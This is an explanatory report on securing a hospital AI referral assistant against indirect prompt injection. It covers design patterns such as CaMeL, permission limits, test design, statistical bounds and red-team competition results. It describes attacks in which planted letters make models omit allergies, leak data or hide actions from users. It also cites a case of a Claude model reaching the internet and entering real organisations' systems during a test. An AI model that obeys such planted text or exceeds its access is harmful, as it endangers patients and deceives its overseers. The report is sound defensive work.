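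Some newer models resist injection much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. With no other defence, GPT-4.1 did what the attacker wanted in 36.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 in none. The paper warns that this result does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, because the attacks were fixed and large tests with adaptive attackers have found some that work on every frontier model. Adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues also defeated models trained to resist injection.

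An instruction hierarchy also resolves only conflicts between instructions. A false statement that a patient has no allergies does not conflict with any instruction, so the hierarchy gives the model no basis for ranking it lower.

### Permissions that the model cannot change

Least privilege means giving a system only the data and actions its task requires. If the referral assistant logs in to the EHR with one account that can open every chart, the EHR cannot distinguish a lookup the nurse needs from one caused by an injected letter. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, recommend capping a product's access at the user's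 rights and then reducing it as far as possible. For the referral assistant, ordinary software could match the patient and issue a permission that opens one chart and expires once the draft is ready.

The system should also process each letter in a new session, with nothing from the previous letter in the prompt. Otherwise, text in one patient's letter could alter the next patient's summary.

Blocking outbound links closes the route that EchoLeak used. The viewer can show drafts as plain text without loading images, and the network can block the assistant's connections to anything except the EHR and the model provider. If a product needs the web, Meta suggests letting it visit only addresses from a trusted source, and never one that the agent constructed.

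A fixed tool list limits what an injected model can do, but it can also stop a general assistant from completing legitimate tasks. One defence supplied with AgentDojo has the model choose the tools it needs before it reads anything untrusted, and the software disables the rest. In a banking simulation, *The Same Zero* (2026) found that no attacks succeeded with this defence, compared with 4.3% without it, but the share of tasks completed fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. A referral product performs the same few tasks, so its developer can write the list by hand, and task completion should fall far less.

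Even a good list of permitted actions must include those the job requires, and an injection can misuse them. For example, it could make an assistant that is allowed to propose blood tests propose the wrong one. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a permission system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly, as if the injection had already succeeded. In 14 (78%) of the cases that the system failed to stop, the attack used the same type of action as the legitimate task.

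The software that receives the model's output should treat that output as if the letter's author had typed it. It should reject order codes that are not in the catalogue and remove invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe how an injected email assistant could use such characters to hide private data in a reply that a careful user reads and approves.

| Control | What would show that it is present |
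|---|---|
| Access to one patient's chart | The EHR refuses when the assistant's account requests a second chart |
| A new session for each letter | Two consecutive assembled prompts, with nothing from the first letter in the second |
| No outbound links | A draft containing the address of a test image, and a server log showing that nobody requested it |
| Fixed tool list | The list from the live system, and a refused call to a tool that is not on it |
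| Output treated as untrusted | A draft with an invalid order code, and the software's record of rejecting it |

### Design patterns that suit healthcare

Permissions limit each action separately. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a group from universities and companies including Google and IBM, instead examine how untrusted text moves through a whole product. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, so they propose six design patterns that prevent untrusted text from triggering harmful actions after an agent reads it. They base their argument on ten worked designs and report no experiments.

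The action-selector pattern is the most restrictive. The model turns a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. A chatbot for patients could use this pattern to send the right link for changing an appointment. Text that an attacker planted in the appointment system would not affect the chatbot's response, because the model never receives that text.

Context minimisation removes text from the prompt once it is no longer needed. In one of the paper's medical examples, a chatbot answers questions about medicines from their official leaflets. The model only finds the relevant passages, and the software displays them word for word, so a manipulated question could still make the chatbot omit a warning but not invent one.

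In another example, a chatbot collects a patient's symptoms, obtains a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. The software deletes the patient's original message before the model writes the explanation. A stricter version records the symptoms in fixed fields with no free text. With such fields, Doctronic's chatbot could not have included a false dosing bulletin in its note to the physician, although a patient could still lie about a symptom.

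The paper's design for screening job applicants is the closest match to a referral inbox. It uses the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model call reads each CV and returns only predefined items, such as years of experience. A second step then ranks the candidates on those items. An applicant can plant text that improves their own score but cannot use it to discredit other applicants. Referral letters could be handled the same way, with one isolated call per letter that picks the specialty and urgency from short lists. However, because appointments are scarce, a letter that falsely claims urgency still delays other patients, even though it doesn't change their summaries.

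Some experimental evidence supports constraining an agent's actions. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a program that repeatedly rewrote its injections, using only feedback on whether they had worked. On a GPT-4o-mini agent, five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero. The adaptive attacks got past four of them, including the PIGuard detector, where the success rate rose from zero to 28%. The exception was Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls.

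Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the document. A request such as "Do what the referrer asks" leaves that choice to the referral letter. "List the tests requested, using codes from our catalogue" fixes the action, though the letter still supplies the details.

### Three ways to follow the Rule of Two

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is a quick way to compare such designs. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent must go without at least one of untrusted input, private data and the ability to act, and a hospital can choose which.

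Removing untrusted input would mean accepting only documents from trusted senders. That would exclude most faxes, and even a trusted clinic may forward text from a patient. Removing private data would mean withholding the chart from the model, but the letter itself contains private information. Most hospitals would probably remove the model's ability to act by requiring a person to approve each draft. Meta warns that this can fail if users confirm requests blindly.

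An agent may also change which of the three capabilities it lacks during a session, as long as the change breaks the path from untrusted input through private data to an action. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet, then permanently disables its outside communication before it accesses internal systems.

Meta otherwise relies on a new session, with an empty context, to separate tasks. This separation fails if the product saves its own output, as Doctronic's did and the referral assistant does, so the software needs to record where each saved summary came from.

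### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps that kind of record for every value an agent handles. It builds on Willison's 2023 dual LLM pattern, which gives tools to one model and untrusted text to another. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with the example of an assistant that finds a colleague's address in an email and sends him a reminder.

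Suppose a hospital extended the referral assistant in the same way, to let it email appointment dates to the referring clinic at the address in the letter. Under CaMeL, the steps would be as follows.

1. The nurse asks the assistant to confirm the appointment. A planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python: open the letter, find the clinic's address, look up the date, send the email.
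2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the letter and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the letter to a second model, which has no tools and must return an email address. Planted text may change the address it returns but cannot add a step to the program.
4. The interpreter stores the address and tags it as derived from the letter. The planning model never sees it.
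5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks a policy that the hospital has written. If the policy permits only addresses in the hospital's directory of clinics, an attacker's address fails, and the interpreter blocks the email or asks a person.

With the dual LLM pattern alone, the email would still have gone to the attacker, because the pattern protects the steps but not the address. CaMeL adds the tags and policies to protect the address too. A vendor may call protection of the steps "control-flow integrity". That term does not cover the address, so the hospital should also ask to see the policies.

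### CaMeL's results, costs and successors

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support this for security but show a large loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code to run on the full benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own rival system.

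Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write its program before it sees any tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance to get reasonable results. Even then, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points on 112 professional tasks. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models improve. In the team's separate security test, which divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents, CaMeL cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%.

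*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. Willison worries that users who receive constant approval requests will start agreeing to everything.

Peters-Gill and colleagues have since extended CaMeL to agents that pass work to each other, as the referral assistant might do with a scheduling agent. They first tested three agents, all running CaMeL, by planting an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinator then pasted that data into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The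 researchers' version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, it reduced attack success to zero but lowered task completion by a further 3.2 points.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program before any of it runs. It can reject a program that takes a sensitive action without first obtaining approval, and can ask the planning model to repair it. A hospital could use this check to require a clinician's signature before any order. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

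Damage is harder to limit when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking, as a product might if the EHR offers no suitable interface. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out branches for everything the screen might show. This kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent into a harmful branch that was already in the plan. Policies are little help here because the same click might close a window or sign an order.

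*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs an unmodified agent inside a sealed virtual machine. Software at the boundary holds back doubtful actions until later events show whether they are harmful, and then a second model or a person decides whether to allow them. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed as many tasks as without the defence. The second model reads untrusted text, so an attacker could try to manipulate it too.

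Hempel and colleagues exclude harm caused by the text of the agent's answer alone, which includes the most serious risk for a hospital. Suppose the nurse asks for a summary and planted text makes CaMeL's second model wrongly write that the patient has no known allergies. The program still runs as planned, and the summary violates no policy because the nurse is allowed to read it. CaMeL can stop a letter from choosing the assistant's actions, but it can't ensure that the summary is accurate.

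### Clinical rules

A clinical rule can catch some false content by comparing a proposed order with facts that the letter's author cannot change. It may allow a renewal only if a clinician has already prescribed the medicine at that dose, reject any dose above a limit, or accept only medicines on an approved list. Doctronic describes its restricted Utah pilot as using rules like these. Such rules apply regardless of the model's reasoning, so a limit on starting doses could have rejected the tripled OxyContin dose from the false bulletin for a patient new to the drug.

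The rule has to check the patient's prescription history, because the same dose may be correct for someone who has taken the drug for years. If the assistant can copy medicines from a letter into that history, an attacker can add a false prescription that makes the dose look normal. The rule should therefore use only entries that a clinician or pharmacist has confirmed. It should also block the order, since a warning that the clinician can dismiss still depends on the clinician's attention.

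As evidence, the vendor can supply the list of rules, the source of each fact the rules use, and a record of the software rejecting a forbidden order. A tester can submit the forbidden order directly, without an injection. *Bounded Agents* tested its tool calls this way.

Rules will not catch a needless blood test ordered at a permitted frequency or a plausible but wrong medicine, and they cannot easily check a paragraph of prose. It is safer to have ordinary software, rather than the model, copy facts already in the chart into the draft. If software copies the allergy list, for example, planted text cannot remove an entry.

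### How much a reviewer catches

The person who approves the draft has to catch anything the rules miss. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* measures this directly, though on a small scale. Six physicians wrote discharge notes with the help of AI drafts, and the researchers audited 50 of the drafts. One draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians deleted the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. With one miss in six, the true miss rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 60%, so the result shows little more than that a reviewer can miss an invented procedure.

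The audit also found six omissions. The researchers compared them with notes that the same physicians had written without AI, found that 21 of the 36 relevant notes left out the same item, and concluded that the missing details probably mattered little. But because good notes often leave things out, a gap that an injection caused in a draft wouldn't look suspicious.

*For the record*, a review of tools that draft clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, leaving about an eighth of them. The paper adds that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice what is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, checking the referral assistant's 800 documents a day would take 60 staff hours, more than twice the estimate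 based on two minutes each.

Vendors may offer editing statistics as evidence of careful review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that studies of AI-drafted replies to patients commonly measure how much clinicians changed the text. These statistics don't measure how many errors clinicians left in the drafts. Measuring that requires putting known errors into drafts and counting how many remain after review, as the mammogram experiment did with its wrong suggestions.

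None of these reviewers faced text that an attacker had written to look plausible. The referral nurse also has a harder job than a doctor who has just seen the patient, because the nurse may have only the letter to compare with the summary. Showing the relevant passage of the letter beside each statement in the summary would help the nurse catch inventions, but it would not reveal an omitted allergy, because there would be no statement to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that such links are hard to make reliable and that users may ignore them if checking becomes tedious. Asking the nurse to look in the letter for allergies and the reason for urgency is likely to work better than asking for a general check.

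### The referral assistant, redesigned

The redesigned assistant handles a letter in this order.

1. Ordinary software matches the patient and obtains permission to read that one chart.
2. A model with no tools and no access to the chart reads the letter in a new session. It returns a short reason for referral, a specialty and an urgency from fixed lists, any allergies mentioned, and codes for the tests requested.
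3. Software copies the allergies and medicines from the chart into the draft, and shows the letter's version beside them.
4. Clinical rules check the requested tests. Orders contain only catalogue codes, with no free text.
5. The nurse sees the draft as plain text next to the letter, and confirms the allergies and urgency from the letter itself. A clinician signs or rejects each order.
6. The saved summary carries a label saying that its content came from an outside document.

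The next table shows how this changes the harms an injection could cause. In the table, "impossible" assumes that the software works as designed, and EchoLeak shows why that assumption needs testing.

| Harm | After the redesign | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A letter makes the assistant open another patient's chart | Impossible | The model has no lookup tool, and the permission covers one chart |
| The assistant signs an order or sends a message | Impossible | Its account has neither right |
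| Patient data leaves through an image, a link or an order's free text | Impossible | The viewer loads nothing, the network blocks other connections, and orders have no free text |
| One letter changes another patient's summary | Impossible | Each letter has its own session |
| The draft leaves out an allergy recorded in the chart | Impossible | Software copies the list |
| The clinician signs a wrong or needless test | Less likely | The rules reject some, and the clinician may reject others |
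| Planted text raises or lowers the urgency | Less likely | The nurse checks it against the letter, but may be hurried |
| Other AI products trust a false summary in the chart | Less likely | The label helps only if those products use it |
| The draft leaves out an allergy that only the letter mentions | Unchanged, unless the nurse checks the letter | The chart has no entry to copy |
| The letter contains a plausible lie about the patient | Unchanged | No control here can tell that it is false |

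The redesign also prevents the assistant from connecting the letter with the chart, because the model that reads the letter never sees the chart. The original assistant read both, so it could point out, for example, that a patient's breathlessness began soon after a change of medicine. A hospital that values such observations could let a model read both and show its comments in a separate box, marked as influenced by an outside document. If that model could access only the one chart and could not send data out, an injection could not steal anything, but it could still mislead the nurse.

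## Testing the product and reading the results

Five harms in the redesigned assistant's table are "impossible" if the software works as designed. An engineer can check most of these directly, for example by using the assistant's account to request a second patient's chart. The harms marked "less likely" or "unchanged" are harder to check, because a model may ignore a planted request nine times and follow it the tenth. To measure them, testers have to attack the product many times and interpret the number of successful attacks.

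### Setting up the test

The hospital starts with its product map and turns each harm into a forbidden outcome, worded so precisely that two people reading the same draft would agree on whether it occurred. "The assistant behaves unsafely" is too vague. For the redesigned assistant, the list might be:

- The draft omits an allergy that the letter mentions.
- The draft gives a lower urgency than the letter supports.
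- The draft proposes a test that the letter does not request.
- The assistant opens a chart other than the matched patient's.
- The viewer contacts an outside web address.
- One patient's letter changes another patient's summary.

The vendor then freezes the deployed configuration by recording every part and its version and changing nothing until the testers finish. If the vendor edits the system prompt halfway through, the results before and after the edit are for different products, and each product has had only half the planned testing.

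The testers work on a non-production copy of the system filled with synthetic patients, since a successful attack on the live EHR could corrupt a real chart. Each synthetic chart can contain a unique invented phrase. If the phrase turns up in another patient's draft or in an outside server's log, the testers know data has leaked. The copy must have no route to real systems, and an engineer should check this before testing begins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems.

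Attack letters can come from public collections, a program that writes and refines attacks, and people. Some of those people need clinical knowledge, because the most dangerous letters may read like ordinary clinical letters. The attack letters should arrive by fax, secure email and the upload page, as real ones do, so that the test includes the effects of text conversion and filtering.

Testers should also know how the defences work, see each draft, and rewrite their letters in response, because fixed attacks can make a weak defence look strong, as Nasr and colleagues showed. Testers with this access will probably succeed more often than an outsider who can only send faxes.

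The hospital and vendor agree in advance on the number of attempts, for example 30 attack designs for each outcome, with each design sent 10 times. Otherwise, a vendor can stop testing before any attack succeeds, and a determined tester can continue until one does.

Software can score any outcome that the system records, such as a chart lookup. Clinicians have to judge the wording of the drafts, preferably without knowing which letters contained an attack. Testers also need a copy of each attack letter without the planted text. If the drafts for both versions omit the allergy, the attack did not cause the omission.

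### Scoring usefulness and security together

A product that rejected every letter would pass all the security tests, so the testers also have to measure ordinary performance on the same build. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely used benchmark that measures both. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing tasks with goals within each simulated workplace produced 629 security cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) later reported over 900 pairs.

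AgentDojo reports three rates:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success is the share of security cases in which the attacker achieves the goal.

The last two rates need not add up to 100%. Of 100 attacked letters, the referral assistant might handle 80 correctly and do what the attacker wanted with 5. The other 15 might produce an error or an unusable draft, which doesn't achieve the attacker's goal but may delay those patients' appointments.

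Ordinary software judges each test case by inspecting the simulated system afterwards, for instance checking whether money left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a good injection might fool it too.

They also found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, because weaker models often tried to follow the attacker's instructions but failed. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that the product is not capable enough to carry out the attack. AgentDojo checks for this by also giving the agent each attacker goal as an ordinary request. Hospital testers can similarly check that the assistant is able to rate a clean letter "routine" before they treat a failed attempt to lower a letter's urgency as evidence that the product resists attack.

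Some instructions in a document are legitimate. A referral letter may ask the hospital to repeat a potassium test within a week, and an assistant that discarded every request in a letter would resist attacks well but miss the repeat test. For this reason, AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses alongside AgentDojo, includes helpful instructions from third parties. The clean letters in a hospital's test should include many such instructions.

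### What zero successes can prove

Suppose the testers send 300 attack letters and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If the true rate were much above 1%, the test would probably have produced at least one success. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same figure.

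| Independent attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When some attacks succeed, the observed success rate also needs an upper bound. The 6 successes in 500 attempts mentioned earlier give an observed rate of 1.2%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%.

These bounds assume independent attempts. If the 300 letters were 30 designs sent 10 times each, the repeats mostly measure how much the model's output varies between runs and add little about untried designs. Counting each design once gives 30 failed attacks and an upper bound of 9.5% on the share of such designs that would work in a test like this. The hospital therefore needs to know the number of designs to tell whether a vendor's "0 of 300" supports a claim of "under 1%" or only "under 10%".

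An attacker can also try more than once. At a true rate of 1% per attempt, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Fifty letters are easy to hide among 200,000. However, the formula usually overstates the risk for many attempts, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The attackers probably succeeded early on the easy tasks and then kept failing on the hard ones. A hospital should therefore ask for measured rates at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating them from a single rate.

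Even a correct bound applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. The calculation treats the 30 designs as a random draw from all the attacks the product will face, but nobody has a list of those attacks, and a real attacker picks whatever works. Testing with 300 typed English letters shows almost nothing about how the product handles handwriting on a fax or a false statement with no instruction in it. The testers should report results separately for each kind of attack and list the kinds they left out.

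### Public competitions

Few hospitals can recruit hundreds of people to attack a system and find its weaknesses, but AI developers can by sponsoring public red-teaming competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition that Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran with the UK AI Security Institute. Over a month in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people tried 1.8 million times to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated jobs, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. In one example, a user persuaded a medical assistant over several messages to look up and reveal another patient's record.

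The average success rate was 12.7%, which hides large differences between types of attack.

| Rule broken | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect injection, the kind that reaches a referral inbox, succeeded several times as often.

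The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt made models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attempts made most models break them in nearly all scenarios. The rates are high partly because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked. But they show that an attacker can develop an attack on one model and use it on another, so keeping the model's name secret is weak protection.

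In the first round of a successor competition, held in late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 indirect injection attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, usually counted an attack as successful only if the agent both carried it out and hid it from the user. In one scenario, a planted email made an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The referral nurse would find it just as hard to spot an allergy omitted in this way.

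Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competitors could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over a longer exchange with the agent. Competitors also chose which models and scenarios to attack, so some received more effort than others.

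The same competition shows how much a rate depends on the denominator. Competitors first experimented and then submitted their more promising attempts for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the submissions. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure, so the hospital needs to know what the vendor counted.

Attacks go out of date, and the organisers have kept collecting new ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a newer public challenge against production agent harnesses, which include both the models and the software around them. These systems are closer to what a hospital buys, so the results may be more useful than those of the earlier rounds.

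### The latest figures from developers

Developers publish their own injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two very different figures. Astra resisted OpenAI's own automated indirect attacks 99.79% of the time. On 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions, with safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts was 8.5%, averaged across scenarios. Both figures are probably accurate, but they measure different attacks and count attempts differently.

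Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026), the company reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), simply calls it "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection", so a hospital should read the card as well as the announcement.

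Opus 5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark are a useful reference point. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts.

| Model | Test | How attempts are counted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, in Anthropic's results | Within 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | Within 15 | 20.0% |
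| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan benchmark, in OpenAI's results | Within 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | Within 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Each query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | Each query | 3.77% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one developer's results and 27.0% in the other's, so the attacks or the settings must have differed. Readers can therefore compare only the rows within each pair, and can't conclude from the table that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

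OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them. A hospital may therefore learn very little from a vendor's near-perfect score on an old test.

### Why a model's score does not carry over to the product

A vendor may write that the referral assistant "runs on a model with 99.8% resistance to prompt injection". This could be true of the model while the product's own resistance rate remains unknown.

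How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting in which the model works. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A product that reads a fax and fills in fields is unlike either setting.

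Safeguards matter just as much. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Some of these safeguards are part of the developer's own products, so a medical vendor that uses the model through the API may not get them. The vendor also writes a different system prompt. In tests with harmful requests rather than injections, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its own app's system prompt made Opus 5 handle the requests better than it did through the API with no system prompt.

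The vendor may also use a cheaper model from the same family, which is sensible for 200,000 documents a year. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. The ranking within a family can also depend on the test. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's indirect attacks succeeded slightly less often against GPT-5.6's Terra and Luna versions than against Sol. But in the Gray Swan results that Schneier quotes, Sol was more robust than the other GPT-5.6 versions.

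Finally, these tests mostly check for harmful actions, such as stealing data or deleting files. Writing a false line about an allergy is not one of those actions, so a model could score perfectly and still do it. A model's score can also make a product look less safe than it is. The redesigned assistant's model has no tools, so most of the attacks in a system card could not do their damage there, whatever the model's score. A good model is a reasonable starting point for a product, but only a test of the deployed configuration can show how the product behaves.

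### How a test can mislead

An honest test report can still give the wrong impression, in at least five ways.

- The testers used only known attack strings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks, and on only one kind of connection to outside data, as VentureBeat points out. A developer can train a model or filter to stop a published list without making it much better against anything else. The hospital should ask how many attacks the testers wrote for this product and whether they could revise them.
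- The testers used a different version. The report should identify the model, system prompt, filters and permissions, and the hospital should compare them with what it will run. "The latest version" identifies nothing.
- An automated judge made mistakes. The judge in Lee, Jang and Choi's medical benchmark missed up to a quarter of the severe cases in one set of expert labels. If a judge misses a quarter of successes, a reported 3% is really about 4%. Clinicians should check a random sample of the cases it marked as safe, as well as those it marked as harmful.
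- The vendor switched on safeguards only for the test. It might set the detector to its strictest threshold and then relax it after the sale, when staff complain about false alarms. Measuring false alarms on the same build exposes this, because the strict setting would flag far too many clean letters.
- An average hid one severe outcome. In the spring 2025 competition, the overall rate of 12.7% was about a third of the rate for prohibited actions caused by indirect injection. The report should give a separate result for every forbidden outcome.

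A report of zero successful attacks needs the same scrutiny. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3%. That is an excellent result for a browser agent, but it does not show that the problem is solved, as the headline suggests it may be.

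### A result table for the referral assistant

Suppose testers attack build 4.2 of the redesigned assistant. They write 30 attack designs for each of three harms to the draft's text and send each design 10 times. They also test the access controls directly, process clean letters, and ask nurses to review drafts with an allergy deliberately removed. All the results below are invented.

| What the testers measured | Result | 95% upper bound | Limit agreed in advance | Verdict |
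|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account opens another patient's chart | 0 of 20 direct requests | Not a rate | None | Pass |
| The viewer contacts an outside address | 0 of 20 drafts | Not a rate | None | Pass |
| The draft omits an allergy that only the letter mentions | 3 of 30 designs (11 of 300 letters) | 24% of designs | No design | Fail |
| The draft understates the urgency | 0 of 30 designs (0 of 300 letters) | 9.5% of designs | No design | Pass |
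| The draft proposes a test that the letter does not request | 2 of 30 designs (5 of 300 letters) | 20% of designs | 3 designs, since a clinician signs each order | Pass |
| The draft of a clean letter omits an allergy | 1 of 300 letters | 1.6% | 3 letters | Pass |
| The detector flags a clean letter | 12 of 1,000 letters | 1.9% | 20 letters | Pass |
| A nurse approves a draft with an allergy missing | 3 of 30 drafts | 24% | 1 draft | Fail |

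A design counts as successful if it worked at least once in its 10 attempts. The first two rows have no upper bound because a fixed rule should refuse the same request every time. For those rows, the variety of the requests matters more than their number.

A vendor could report that attacks on the draft succeeded in 16 of 900 letters, or 1.8%. In 11 of those 16, the draft omitted allergies, and all 11 came from three attack designs that worked in 11 of their 30 attempts, or 37%. An attacker who found one of these designs would keep using it, so 37% is a better guide to the danger than 1.8%.

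The nurses are the next safeguard, and they missed one in ten altered drafts. If they miss the same share in a real attack, about 3.7% of letters using a working design would lead to an approved summary without the allergy. If 20 such letters arrived in a year, the chance of at least one approved omission would be about 53%. This estimate is rough because it rests on 30 altered drafts and on nurses who knew they were in a test, but the risk is still far too high for an error that could kill a patient.

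The hospital should therefore not use build 4.2 for allergies, but it doesn't have to reject the whole product. The vendor could remove allergies from the model's task and have ordinary software search the letter for words such as "allergy" and "reaction", then show the nurse each passage it finds. The nurse would enter the allergies by hand. The search would miss unusual wording and poor handwriting, so the nurse would still need to read the letter.

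After the repair, the testers need new attack designs. If they reused the three that worked, the vendor could pass by blocking only those three. The testers should also resend the clean letters, because a change that stops attacks may make the assistant worse at its ordinary work.

The hospital also has to decide how to act on the urgency result. It met the agreed limit, but up to 9.5% of similar designs might still work, and the nurse uses the urgency to decide how soon a patient is seen. If another 29 new designs all failed, that upper bound would fall to just below 5%. The hospital could pay for those extra tests, or it could start with referrals to specialties where a wrong urgency would do less harm.

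## What existing certificates, audits and laws cover

Few vendors will offer a result table like the one for build 4.2. Most keep certificates and audit reports, because large customers have asked for the same ones for years. For each document, the hospital needs to know who issued it, what the issuer examined, what period it covers, and whether anyone tried to inject instructions into the product.

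### SOC 2 reports

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accounting firm's opinion on a service provider's controls. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, publishes the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Fitzgerald (2026), in *The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, a blog post from a compliance software company, counts 61 criteria, 33 of them under security. Every report must cover security, and the vendor chooses which of the other categories to add. The referral assistant's vendor could leave out processing integrity, the category closest to whether the product's output is accurate.

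A Type 1 report covers the design and implementation of the controls at one point in time. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, which Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* gives as 6 to 18 months. Type 2 is much better evidence that staff follow the vendor's procedures, but neither type requires the auditor to attack the product.

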